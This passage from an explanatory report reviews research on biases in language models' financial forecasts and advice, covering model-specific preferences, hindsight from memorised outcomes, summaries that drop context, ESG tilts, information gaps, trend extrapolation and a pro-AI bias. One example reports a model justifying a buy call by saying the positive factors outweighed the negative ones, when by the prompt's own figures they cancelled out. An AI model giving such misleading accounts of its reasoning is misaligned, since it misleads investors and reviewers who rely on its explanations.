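The differences between models are much larger than those between sectors. Energy scored highest for three models, and technology, utilities and basic materials for one each. The gap between the highest and lowest sector was statistically significant for all models except GPT-4.1 and Mistral, although comparing the two extremes of eleven sectors makes a significant gap easier to find. The same four models also had significant gaps by company size. Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies and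 attribute it to the greater amount of training text about them. But the scores show only that choices about large companies were more consistent, which could include consistent advice to sell.

A separate test did measure direction, by setting a momentum argument (that a recent price trend will continue) against a contrarian one (that it will reverse). All six models chose the contrarian side more often, although the difference was not significant for Gemini or Mistral.

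The researchers then strengthened the case against each model's preference and recorded how often the decision flipped. When the models saw only contrary arguments, nearly every decision flipped. When they saw some supporting arguments but more contrary ones, such as two against three, the flip rate dropped sharply, most of all for Llama and DeepSeek. In another version, each side had the same number of arguments, but the contrary ones predicted a larger price move. Even when the contrary arguments predicted a 15% move and the supporting ones predicted 5%, most models flipped in fewer than 60% of cases.

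Lee and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a strong prior that is counted only once could have the same effect. In the arithmetic above, a single extra argument with a ratio of 0.7 leaves a model that started at 65% still above 50%. Their measure of uncertainty fits this simpler explanation. DeepSeek was confident when the evidence was balanced and became less so when it turned against its preference, while GPT-4.1 did the reverse. Bayes' rule predicts both patterns. Strong contrary evidence with a ratio of 0.2 moves a model from 90% to 64%, which is closer to an even chance, but moves a neutral model from 50% to 17%, which is further away.

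The invented arguments are the weakest part of the design. Two arguments can both predict a 5% move without being equally convincing. If the sell case for a company were better written, a model with no view of the company could choose "sell" ten times out of ten and score 1. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasoning model can add up the percentages, so the test may show little about many current models. The test is still good evidence that models given the same material can reach firm and different conclusions. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) examines whether changing a single neuron can adjust such a preference.

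### Goals the request doesn't name

"Is this a good investment?" could be about the next quarter or the next twenty years, and it could come from a day trader or a pension fund. When the request doesn't specify, the model assumes a time horizon and a type of investor based on the wording, the earlier conversation and its training. Two models that agree on every probability can therefore disagree on whether to buy.

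*Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, measured how telling a model the purpose of a task affects a judgement that should not depend on that purpose. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini read companies' earnings calls and score their business sentiment from −1 to 1. One version of the prompt added a sentence saying that the score would later help to predict the company's monthly stock return. The researchers then compared the returns of the fifth of companies with the highest scores and the fifth with the lowest.

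GPT-4o-mini's training text ends in October 2023. For months before that date, the gap in returns was 1.55 percentage points a month with the extra sentence and 1.07 without it. For later months, up to the end of 2024, the gaps were nearly the same, at 2.27 and 2.24. The extra accuracy seems to have come from remembered outcomes, which the stated purpose made the model more likely to use. Scores for competitive pressure, used to predict earnings, followed the same pattern, and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results on stock returns.

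In one case, the researchers asked GPT-5 for the sentiment of First Republic, an American bank, in April 2023. When the prompt stated the purpose, the model's written reasoning included the bank's failure on 1 May, and the score was −0.55. When the prompt left the purpose out, the reasoning covered only the earnings call, and the score was 0.3.

Opening the conversation with a general question about whether sentiment scores predict stock returns produced about as large a change as stating the purpose outright in the prompt. Telling the model to audit its own score for hindsight reduced the extra predictive power by about 45%.

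This effect differs from that of a fixed worldview. Cao and colleagues changed only the purpose and kept the model and the earnings call the same, so a stable preference for certain companies can't explain the difference in scores. A tester could look for a fixed preference by keeping the purpose the same and changing only the model or the company. The two effects are easy to confuse in practice, because a bank's research desk and its lending desk may get different scores from the same model for the same call. After October 2023, the extra sentence may still have changed the scores, but any changes no longer helped to predict returns. A firm that tests a model on past data with the purpose in the prompt may therefore expect too much of it on new data.

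### What the answer leaves out and how it is worded

A summary can change a decision without containing a false statement. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to shorten companies' quarterly filings and earnings calls to under 5% of their length. Two other models then judged the outlook for the shares as good, neutral or bad, based on either the summary or the original. The summary changed the judgement for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. When the models read the original a second time, the judgement changed for only 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls.

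The summaries mainly lost context. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. Restoring the missing context brought back the original judgement in 37% of the filings where it had changed, while adding the same number of random or routine facts did so in 16% to 19%. Summaries from different models also shifted the judgement in different directions, and those from two of the models led to different judgements on about a quarter of the documents. Models made these judgements, so human analysts might react differently. But in a commercial forecasting system, predictions of stock returns were less accurate when based on plain summaries than on the full documents, which suggests that the lost context was useful.

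A model's explanation can make a judgement based on its prior look like a calculation. *Your AI, Not Your View* gives an example in which a model read two reasons for the shares of Diamondback Energy to rise by 5% and two for them to fall by 5%. It recommended buying and explained that the positive factors outweighed the negative ones, giving a positive net effect. The net effect was actually zero by the figures in the prompt. A reader who saw only the explanation would think that the evidence had settled the matter.

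### Which judgements are most exposed

Bayes' rule implies that a prior matters most when the evidence is mixed or thin, because the likelihood ratio is then close to 1. If a company's accounts plainly show that it has broken the terms of a loan, the prior should make little difference to the model's judgement. But the prior can easily determine the model's answer on whether a new chief executive will improve the company, since a few interviews and one quarter's results hardly favour either answer.

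Vague criteria increase the influence of a model's prior beliefs. Most readers will agree on whether a résumé shows five years' experience with a certain software package. But if a recruiter asks for "leadership potential", the model has to choose the standard and decide how much weight to give each sign that a candidate meets it. The higher scores that He and colleagues found on value-laden questions are consistent with this explanation, but they aren't a direct test of it.

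Distant outcomes are a problem for two reasons. Today's evidence is usually a poor guide to the cement market in 2045, so the ratio is again close to 1. Nobody can score the forecast for years either, and by then the organisation will probably have replaced the model. A forecast of next quarter's sales may start from an equally poor prior, but the company's results will soon expose a consistent error.

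Some judgements are never checked against outcomes. A bank sees which of its borrowers default but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An employer can't observe how well a rejected candidate would have done the job, and a ministry can't observe the effects of a policy it dropped. Unless a reviewer catches the error, a model can go on wrongly marking down a certain kind of applicant indefinitely, because there is no record of how the people it turns away would have done.

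## Do analysts who write with language models take on the models' beliefs about companies?

In a December 2025 study of ESG beliefs, Li and Yu gave investor surveys to a set of language models and found that the models put more weight on environmental and social matters than people did. They then found the same tilt in the published recommendations of stock analysts whose reports contained AI-written text. The survey results are fairly solid for the models they cover, but the link to analysts is based on 59 people and has several other possible explanations.

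### The models' answers to investor surveys

The questions came from two surveys. *Sustainable Investing in Practice* (Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, 2026) surveyed 509 equity fund managers between November 2023 and February 2024. *Four facts about ESG beliefs and investor portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues) surveyed American clients of the fund company Vanguard in six rounds from 2021 to 2023, with about 2,000 responses in each round.

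Li and Yu gave these questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral (they write ten in the text but list twelve in the tables). Each model answered each question 100 times at a low randomness setting. Each prompt began with an instruction to answer as a fund manager or a retail investor at the time of the original survey. In the table below, the first six rows compare the models with fund managers, and the last two compare them with Vanguard's clients.

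| Question | People | Average of models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of environmental and social performance among six drivers of company value (1 = most important) | 5.01 | 4.63 | 5.23 | 6.00 |
| Financial materiality, average of eight topics (0 to 4) | 2.29 | 2.84 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| Materiality of greenhouse gas emissions (0 to 4) | 2.50 | 3.41 | 2.78 | 2.00 |
| Expected share performance of good performers (−2 to +2) | 0.57 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
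| Expected share performance of bad performers (−2 to +2) | −0.70 | −1.22 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Would accept some loss of return for better performance | 27% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Expected yearly return, market minus ESG portfolio | 1.93 points | 0.20 points | 0.39 points | 0.50 points |
| High concern about climate change | 49% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Financial materiality* means how much a topic matters to a company's long-term value. The gap between models and managers on this measure was widest for emissions and ecological damage. It was nearly zero for the treatment of suppliers (2.36 against 2.31).

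The models were less pessimistic than people about returns from ESG investing. Vanguard's clients expected 7.13% a year from the American market over ten years and 5.20% from an ESG portfolio, while the models expected 6.80% and 6.60% on average. Seven of the eleven models that gave figures expected the ESG portfolio to lag the market, yet all twelve had predicted that companies with good environmental and social performance would beat others. These answers don't form one coherent forecast, although the assigned role differed between the two questions and an ESG portfolio isn't the same thing as a well-run company.

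The reasons the models gave had more to do with values. When asked for the most important reason to invest in ESG portfolios, they chose "it is the right thing to do" in 61% of answers and protection against climate risk in the other 39%, and never chose higher returns. Among Vanguard's clients, 48% had no specific reason.

Li and Yu report that newer models tilt less, but this holds only for some developers and some questions. GPT-5's average materiality score equals the managers', and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked environmental and social performance last of the six drivers every time. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored materiality at 3.52, up from 2.81 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also accepted lower returns in every run, so their tilt had faded only from their judgements about what affects a company's value. Developers have since replaced all twelve models.

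### Uniform within a model, less so between models

Li and Yu describe the models' beliefs as highly uniform. The standard deviation of expected returns, a measure of spread, was below 1 percentage point for the models and between 4 and 5 for Vanguard's clients. However, asking one model the same question 100 times at low randomness is closer to asking one person 100 times than to asking 100 people, so the relevant sample is the twelve models.

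How much those twelve models agree depends on the question. All of them expressed high concern about climate change in every run. When asked how much return they would give up, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash always answered that no trade-off exists. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash always accepted a loss of 0.11 to 0.50 percentage points a year, and GPT-5 nearly always chose 0.01 to 0.10. *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* (2025) also found that models give different answers to some sustainability questions. A broker that changes its model supplier may therefore also change the assumption about this trade-off.

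Investors' views differ, and the differences last. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the Vanguard research, differences between individuals explain far more of the variation in expected ESG returns than the timing of their answers does, and demographics explain almost none of it.

This variety is useful because independent errors partly cancel out when forecasts are averaged. If 40 analysts' return forecasts each miss by about 5 points in random directions, their average will typically miss by about 0.8 points. But if using the same model also shifts all 40 forecasts by 1 point in the same direction, averaging doesn't reduce that shift, however many analysts contribute.

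### Are fund managers the right yardstick?

Edmans and colleagues deliberately left stock analysts out of their survey because they wanted responses from the people who make investment decisions. Li and Yu therefore measure the models' tilt relative to those decision-makers' responses but look for its effects among analysts.

Fund managers' answers also reflect their obligations. Most of those who refused to give up any return said their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in clients' interests, ruled it out. Fund mandates, company policies, clients' wishes or concern for the fund's reputation had changed the decisions of 72%. A model has no clients, but Li and Yu told it to answer as a fund manager, so its readiness to give up returns imitates the role poorly, whatever the merits of the trade-off.

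The managers' averages also hide disagreement. Among managers of traditional funds, 45% expected good environmental and social performers to earn extra returns, 44% expected no difference and 11% expected lower returns. The low rank in the first row of the table does not show that respondents dismissed these issues, because they had to put something last and 85% of them still rated at least one environmental or social issue as material.

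The managers may also be wrong. More of them linked carbon emissions with lower returns than with higher ones, but Edmans and colleagues say that academic research finds either a link with higher returns or no link.

Chen, Li and colleagues surveyed 505 sell-side analysts in China, who work for brokers and publish recommendations for investors. The survey covers the right profession for comparison, though in a different market. According to Li and Yu, these analysts put shareholder value first even on environmental questions. The research also draws on 273,664 analyst reports from 2013 to 2022, nearly all from before ChatGPT's release, so it could serve as a baseline for analysts working without a chatbot.

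### The tilt in analysts' recommendations

Li and Yu checked 32,516 reports by 811 analysts at 19 brokers for AI-written text. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. It flagged 105 reports by 59 analysts, and classed 29 of them as fully AI-generated, 9 as mainly AI-generated, 34 as mixed and 33 as mainly human with some AI text. Li and Yu count an analyst as an AI user from the date of the analyst's first flagged report.

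About 70% of the flagged reports discussed ESG or sustainability, compared with 35.5% of the others. The flagged reports averaged 4.4 sentences on the subject, compared with 1.3 in the others.

Li and Yu then compared the 59 analysts' recommendations before and after the first flagged report, using ESG scores from the ratings company MSCI, which run from 0 to 10. The average score of companies with a "buy" recommendation rose from 4.17 to 4.52, about a quarter of the standard deviation across companies. The rise has a t-value of 3.5. (A t-value is a difference divided by its standard error, and about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

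However, the companies these analysts rated "sell" also had higher scores afterwards, by 0.11. A general rise in scores, or a change in which companies the analysts covered, would raise the scores of both groups, so it is better to compare the two increases. Scores rose by 0.24 more in the "buy" group than in the "sell" group, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives that difference a t-value of only about 1.8. For upgrades compared with downgrades, the difference is 0.09 and the t-value about 0.5. With a second set of scores, from the data company LSEG, even the rise in the "buy" group alone was only marginally significant.

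Their regression is a stronger test, because it compares the 59 with other analysts and allows for differences between companies. Leaving out the control variables, it is:

Optimism = β₁ × (AI use × ESG score) + β₂ × AI use + β₃ × ESG score + fixed effects

Optimism is the analyst's rating, on a five-step scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy", minus the median rating that other analysts gave the company over the previous year. AI use is 1 after an analyst's first flagged report and 0 otherwise. β₃ measures how optimism varies with the ESG score when AI use is 0, and β₁ measures how much that relationship changes when AI use is 1.

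With MSCI scores, β₁ is 0.079, so the difference in optimism between a company near the top of the range (6.5) and one near the bottom (2.0) grows by about 0.35 of a rating step. This is roughly equivalent to moving one recommendation in three by a full step. LSEG scores give almost the same figure, and both results are significant at the 5% level.

β₂ is −0.41, which changes how the result reads. The full shift after a first flagged report is −0.41 + 0.079 × the company's score, and this is negative for any score below about 5.2. The average company scores 4.45. By this estimate, optimism fell by 0.25 of a step for a company scoring 2.0 and rose by only 0.10 for one scoring 6.5. Li and Yu stress growing optimism about companies with high scores, but with the MSCI data most of the movement is growing pessimism about companies with low ones. With LSEG scores the break-even point lies slightly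 below the average company, so the shift is more even.

*Fixed effects* give each analyst, company and period its own baseline. The analyst baseline accounts for an analyst's lasting tendency to be more optimistic or pessimistic than colleagues. The company baseline accounts for lasting reasons a company attracts unusual ratings, and the period baseline accounts for moods that affected all analysts alike.

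The baselines do not remove an analyst's lasting preference for companies with high ESG scores. The regression fits a single link between ESG scores and optimism for everyone whose AI use is 0. If the 59 analysts had always favoured such companies, β₁ could be positive even if AI had changed nothing. The baselines also do not account for anything else that changed for an analyst at about the time they started using AI, such as a move to another broker or a new report template with a sustainability section.

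### Who counts as a user

Membership in the group of 59 depends on the detector's scores, and even a few errors would matter in a group that small. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram on 1,992 human-written passages. It wrongly flagged none of them at a threshold of 0.5 or more, and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.1. Li and Yu's lowest category starts at 0.12, close to the looser threshold. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 33 wrong flags in 32,516 reports, as many as the lowest category contains. But that rate is based on two passages, and the test included no analyst reports, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

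Missed users are probably far more numerous, because the detector can find only pasted text. Li and Yu class 7.3% of their analysts as users, far below the 58% in the survey by Christ and colleagues. Only 13 of the 190 analysts in that survey used AI to draft reports or memos. Detectors can also miss pasted text. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, covered in The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, detectors missed more AI text when the model had imitated a particular writer.

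Analysts in the comparison group who used a model undetected would normally make a real effect look smaller. Their presence also means that the study measures only the behaviour of analysts who published a model's wording. The 59 analysts issued 699 recommendations after their first flagged report but published only 105 flagged reports. Most of those recommendations therefore came without detected AI text, so a model could have influenced them only through undetected use or a lasting change in how the analyst thinks.

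### Other explanations

The doubled share of reports on ESG may reflect which passages analysts give to chatbots, rather than the chatbots' influence on analysts. Sustainability passages are often routine, and an analyst short of time might have a chatbot write them. Such formulaic prose might also be more likely to be wrongly flagged as AI-written. The comparison between the two groups of reports does not adjust for length, industry or author.

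AI tools may also make reports broader in general. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) used a product launch, rather than detectors, to study the effect of AI. In December 2023, the data supplier FactSet added a generative AI tool to its platform at no extra charge. Reports that cited FactSet afterwards covered 24% more topics, relative to other reports. A broader report is more likely to mention emissions even if the model has no view about them. A 24% increase would not by itself double the share of reports that mention ESG, but it could account for part of the gap.

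The same research suggests how a model's emphasis could get into a report without changing the analyst's mind. After the tool arrived, earnings forecasts in FactSet reports became less accurate relative to those of other analysts, mainly when the analyst had many companies to cover or a small team. Xue and colleagues blame limited human attention, because a statistical model given the same information did no worse than before. An overloaded analyst might leave a paragraph on climate risk in the draft because she has no time to question it. However, they did not measure whether reports tilted towards ESG, and they observed citations of FactSet, not use of the AI tool.

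Analysts also choose when to adopt AI, and their reasons may affect their recommendations. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, by Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, found that authors on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish stock analysis, were more likely to adopt AI when they faced obstacles to getting information. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes how AI led authors to cover more companies, particularly small and neglected ones. If brokers' analysts changed their coverage similarly, the average ESG score of their "buy" list could change even if their opinions did not. Li and Yu state that coverage stayed the same, but the higher scores in the "sell" group are a reason to check this.

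Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, which made it possible to separate the effect of AI on analysts' work from their reasons for adopting it. Christ and colleagues describe research which found that, during the ban, AI-written text in Italian analysts' reports declined and analysts who had used ChatGPT made less accurate earnings forecasts. The same method could test for an ESG tilt, although few analysts change many recommendations in a month. Experiments on reliance avoid the problem of analysts choosing whether to use AI, because the experimenters control what advice people see.

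Even if analysts' views did shift toward a model's, their recommendations might have improved. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that the sentiment of AI-assisted posts on Seeking Alpha predicted later returns, so those posts contained useful information. Li and Yu did not test whether the 59 analysts' recommendations earned more or less after the change.

No replication of the analyst result, or published reply to it, seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) studies the environmental attitudes in models' answers, so it bears only on the survey half. Analysts' use of AI has changed considerably since 2024. Celent's *AI Powered Analyst* (2026) describes 20 AI uses built into the daily work of research staff at the bank UBS. The trade magazine IPE reports that 70% of large asset managers expect AI to eventually take over routine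 "maintenance" coverage of companies. More research now passes through models, but the tilt in some newer models is weaker, so the effect today could be larger or smaller than the one measured in 2023 and 2024.

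## When a forecast leans, is the cause the model's values or what it has not read?

Suppose a model predicts that the cement maker's shares will rise by 10% in six months, and its forecasts for similar companies usually turn out too high as well. Post-training may have taught the model to give encouraging answers, or it may have read nothing about the regulator's fine. Or the shares may have risen for three months in a row, and the model may have assumed the rise would continue. Assuming that trends continue is a *habit of inference*, a consistent way of turning evidence into an estimate. It can bias a forecast even when the model has all the relevant facts and no tendency to favour the company.

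A model's values and gaps in its reading can produce the same lean, but a tester should be able to distinguish them by changing the input. If the model lacked information, adding the missing news should correct the forecast. If the tester removes the company's name and leaves only a column of past returns, missing news about the company can't explain any lean that remains, so it must come from a habit of inference or a general optimism set in training. Using an invented company also helps, because no model has read more about it than another.

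### An American and a Chinese model on Chinese companies

*When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate the causes. It compares ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Given each company's name and ticker code, each model predicted the share price and earnings per share at the end of 2024, five to six months after its training text ended, and wrote a short description of the business. ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap equal to 12.5% of the average actual price. ChatGPT also forecast higher earnings and wrote more positive descriptions.

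ChatGPT's forecasts were also less accurate than DeepSeek's, with an average error 12% larger for prices and 68% larger for earnings. But even DeepSeek's price forecasts missed by about 8.8 yuan on average, more than 40% of the average forecast, as Bohui Zhang (2026) calculated in a discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad*. The same calculation for earnings gives an average miss of about 2.7 yuan a share, when the companies earned only about 0.6 yuan on average. A few extreme forecasts probably account for much of that.

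These errors are so large partly because the prompt contained no share price, accounts or news. A model that hadn't learned the June 2024 share price in training had to estimate it. An analyst would normally supply the current price, which might make the gap between the two models much smaller.

Cao and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had read too little Chinese news. Over the two years to June 2024, the average company appeared in about 27 articles in Chinese media and fewer than 2 in American media. For each company, they measured how far the bad news was confined to Chinese outlets:

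Negative-news gap = (C − U) / (C + U)

The negative-news gap is the number of negative articles in Chinese media minus the number in US media, divided by the total of the two. Nine Chinese articles and one American article give 0.8, and a value of 1 means that only Chinese outlets reported bad news. The positive-news gap is calculated in the same way. When almost all the bad news was in Chinese outlets, ChatGPT's price forecast was about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's. When almost all the good news was in Chinese outlets, ChatGPT's forecast was about 0.7 yuan lower than DeepSeek's. A general bias in favor of Chinese companies can't explain why the difference changed direction.

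They then repeated the comparison under other conditions.

| Condition | ChatGPT's price forecast minus DeepSeek's |
|---|---|
| Original test | 2.42 yuan |
| Chinese companies also listed in the US | about 1.7 yuan |
| Chinese news added to both prompts | −0.80 yuan, not significant |
| 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names | small, not significant |
| 5,844 US companies | −0.15, not significant |
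| Prompts in Mandarin | 1.52 yuan |
| Web search switched on | 0.53 yuan |
| GPT-5 nano in place of ChatGPT 4.1 | 1.66 yuan |

Companies with a US listing publish more in English and get more American coverage, so a smaller forecast gap for them is consistent with missing information as the cause. The added-news test is more direct because it gave both models summaries of all the Chinese articles about each company. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan, while DeepSeek's hardly changed.

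Because the gap closed completely, Cao and colleagues conclude that the news was probably missing from ChatGPT's training text rather than weakly learned. They reason that a weakly learned belief would have offset some of the effect of the new articles, leaving part of the gap. This reasoning is doubtful because models sometimes drop a prior belief altogether when the prompt contains evidence. The result is also consistent with training having made the model optimistic in a way that shows only when it has no other evidence.

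If ChatGPT were more optimistic than DeepSeek by default, its forecasts should also have been higher for the invented companies and the US companies. A sample of 100 invented companies could miss a moderate difference, and Bohui Zhang asks how a model can give a meaningful forecast for a company that has no accounts. The US sample is much larger and more convincing. Together with the reversal for good news, it makes an information gap the most likely cause of most of this lean. The evidence still comes mainly from one pair of models and one forecasting date, and comparing two models can't reveal a lean that they share.

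### Why nobody can know the direction in advance

When a model's training text includes little about a company, the direction its forecast leans depends on whether the missing news is good or bad. Chinese outlets published about two more negative than positive articles per company, so ChatGPT's training text mostly lacked bad news and its forecasts were too optimistic. In a country where the local press mainly reprints companies' own announcements, the same model might lack mostly good news and be too pessimistic. Developers rarely disclose their training text in enough detail for an analyst to check which kind is missing. Cutting every forecast by 12.5% would make the forecasts worse for companies whose good news was missing.

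Web search closed 78% of the price gap, so the problem is smaller for a model with a search tool. Cao and colleagues suggest that the rest remained because search results vary in relevance. An analyst who adds local-language articles to the prompt should do better.

Missing recent data can also bias a forecast in either direction. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that ChatGPT's real-time forecasts of US inflation were "largely inaccurate and stale". A stale forecast is too low when inflation is rising and too high when it is falling. ChatGPT's forecasts for past dates had matched standard benchmarks, possibly because the model had memorized the figures. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) showed that models can recall exact economic figures from before their training cutoff, even when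 told to ignore information from after the forecast date.

Cao and colleagues also looked for the lean among human analysts. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, US-based analysts' earnings forecasts for Chinese companies rose relative to those of China-based analysts, by 0.4% of the share price. The shift was larger where only Chinese outlets carried bad news about a company, and it reversed where only they carried good news. For US companies the shift was 0.26%, which was not statistically significant but isn't very different from 0.4%. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because they don't know which analysts used AI and other events could have caused the change. China, for example, began to drop its COVID restrictions within days of ChatGPT's launch. The evidence is weaker than for the ESG tilt, where Li and Yu could at least identify reports that contained AI-written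 text.

### Optimism without missing news

Models can also be too optimistic about companies they can't identify. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for unnamed stocks, in 500 randomly chosen cases between 1926 and 2023, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. The forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the returns in the prompts and 1.12% for the actual next-month returns. The first version of the study (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) reported 2.2% against 1.15% on a larger sample.

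Missing company news can't explain why GPT-4o's return forecasts were too high. This was partly because the model rarely forecast a negative return, but its higher forecasts were also too high. It also underestimated the uncertainty. The ranges that should have contained 80% of outcomes contained 69%, mostly because the model allowed for too few large gains. A simple preference for good news would not make it overestimate returns in a typical month while underestimating the chance of large gains.

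Post-training can change a model's probabilities, though the best test of this has a flawed measure. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models for the chance that, say, a project would succeed and separately for the chance that it would fail. They scored each pair of answers as follows and called a positive score optimistic:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

This measure adds a model's probabilities for success and failure and subtracts 100, so it shows whether the two total more than 100, not whether the model gives success a higher probability than failure. A model that answers 60 for success and 55 for failure scores +15, and so does one that answers 55 for success and 60 for failure. Of the 16 models, 14 scored as optimistic, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored as pessimistic.

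Their comparison of models before and after post-training is still useful because each pair shared the same pre-training. The score rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models, so post-training probably caused the change, and its direction depended on the model family. When a scenario stated the true probability, every model repeated it and the skew vanished. A tendency from post-training can therefore disappear when the prompt supplies the answer, so the added-news test on Chinese companies couldn't identify the cause by itself.

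*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) raised or lowered a model's optimism by adjusting one internal feature while keeping the news it read the same.

A model can be less optimistic than people. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) had GPT-5.4 play the finance chiefs of specific companies and rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. Across 6,075 survey responses from 2002 to 2025, the model averaged 56.6 and the real finance chiefs averaged 60.1. The prompts often included a person's earlier answers, so the result is weak evidence about the model's own forecasts.

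### Extending recent trends

The best-documented habit of inference is giving too much weight to recent results. In 1,283 contests, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank ten unnamed stocks by their expected return in the coming week, based on the previous twelve weeks. Like human contestants, the model gave the latest weeks the most weight. But stocks that had just done well tended to fall back, so the stocks it ranked higher did slightly worse on average than those it ranked lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar habit when forecasting the US market. The most effective change to the prompt reduced the habit by about 30%.

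Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found the same tendency to extend recent trends in Qwen3-32B, a newer open model. When two stocks had identical returns except that one returned 10 percentage points more in the latest month, the model's forecast for that stock was about 4 percentage points higher. They suggest that models learn this from financial journalism and analyst reports, and that human raters who also extend trends may reinforce it. Further training on actual returns reversed the tendency, but they didn't test where it came from.

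How far a forecaster should extend a trend depends on how persistent the series is. In the simplest case:

Forecast = average + ρ × (latest value − average)

Here ρ is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next period. Suppose monthly sales average 100 and the latest figure is 150. If ρ is 0.2, the best forecast is 110. A forecaster who thinks ρ is 0.6 will predict 130. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved as if ρ were close to its true value, while smaller models from the same developers overestimated it. These are all old models, but Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, which is newer, still overreacted at every level of persistence they tried.

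Recent trading simulations also show large differences between models. The AI traders in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) based their expectations mostly on the latest returns. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash came closer than GPT-5 Mini to rational expectations, where traders make no systematic errors. Qwen3-14B produced price bubbles when it reasoned before answering, but not when reasoning was switched off. Reasoning may help a model apply Bayes' rule but still lead it to extend a trend too far.

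Trend-following doesn't explain every shared lean. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang Qiyu, 2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after the market had fallen. If the models had projected the fall forward, they would have given more "sell" calls. However, the figures exclude "hold" answers, which may indicate doubt.

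The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which Zhang Qiyu calculated made them equivalent to only 1.03 independent forecasters. This follows almost automatically from their agreement, since when models all output "buy", they are right or wrong together. A bank that consults three suppliers' models to get three opinions still gets little more than one independent opinion.

### Is it a bias to recommend AI?

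Most of those 24 stocks were technology companies, and models recommend AI itself very often. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus asked 17 models 100 questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Each question asked for a top five, such as the best investment sectors or fields to study, without mentioning AI. Four models were proprietary (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast), and anyone could download the other 13.

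| Advice | Proprietary: lists that included AI | Proprietary: average rank of AI | Open: lists that included AI | Open: average rank of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 100% | 1.00 | 93% | 1.47 |
| Fields to study | 99% | 1.02 | 96% | 1.51 |
| Careers | 84% | 1.31 | 60% | 2.13 |
| Investments | 70% | 1.54 | 52% | 2.06 |

The ranks cover only the lists that included AI. Proprietary models put it first in every list of start-up ideas. The 70% figure for investments is striking because some of those questions asked for asset classes or portfolio strategies, and AI is neither.

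These figures don't show that the advice was wrong. AI had been a strong investment for several years, and a good adviser might have named it every time. Trabelsi and colleagues reply that such consistency suggests a rigid default rather than a real assessment, and that experts were more cautious about AI. But a correct judgement could be just as consistent, and the experts may be wrong. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 47% between 7 October and 20 November 2026, but the prompts set no time horizon, so the fall doesn't settle whether the advice was wrong. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven models repeatedly favoured stocks such as Apple and Microsoft, but that preference could also have been correct.

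Salaries make a better test because they have a right answer. Trabelsi and colleagues took 2,000 job titles from US records of applications for H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign workers. Half were AI jobs, and the rest were non-AI jobs in the same occupation, place and industry. They measured the percentage by which each model's estimates were above or below the recorded salaries, then compared the averages for the two groups. If AI jobs pay more, the recorded salaries already include that. A model with no lean might overestimate salaries by 5%, but it would do so equally for both groups.

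The proprietary models overestimated AI salaries by an average of 10.3 percentage points more than other salaries. The gap ranged from 4.9 points for Grok to 13.0 for Claude, and averaged 4.2 points for open models. On a salary of $150,000, an extra 10 points is $15,000, enough to distort a pay negotiation.

Even this test has weaknesses. The records are from the 2024 financial year, and AI pay may have risen by the time the models answered. If AI staff receive more of their pay in bonuses and shares, a model that had learned total pay from job websites would also look biased. In both cases, the apparent bias would come from the model's information rather than from valuing AI more highly.

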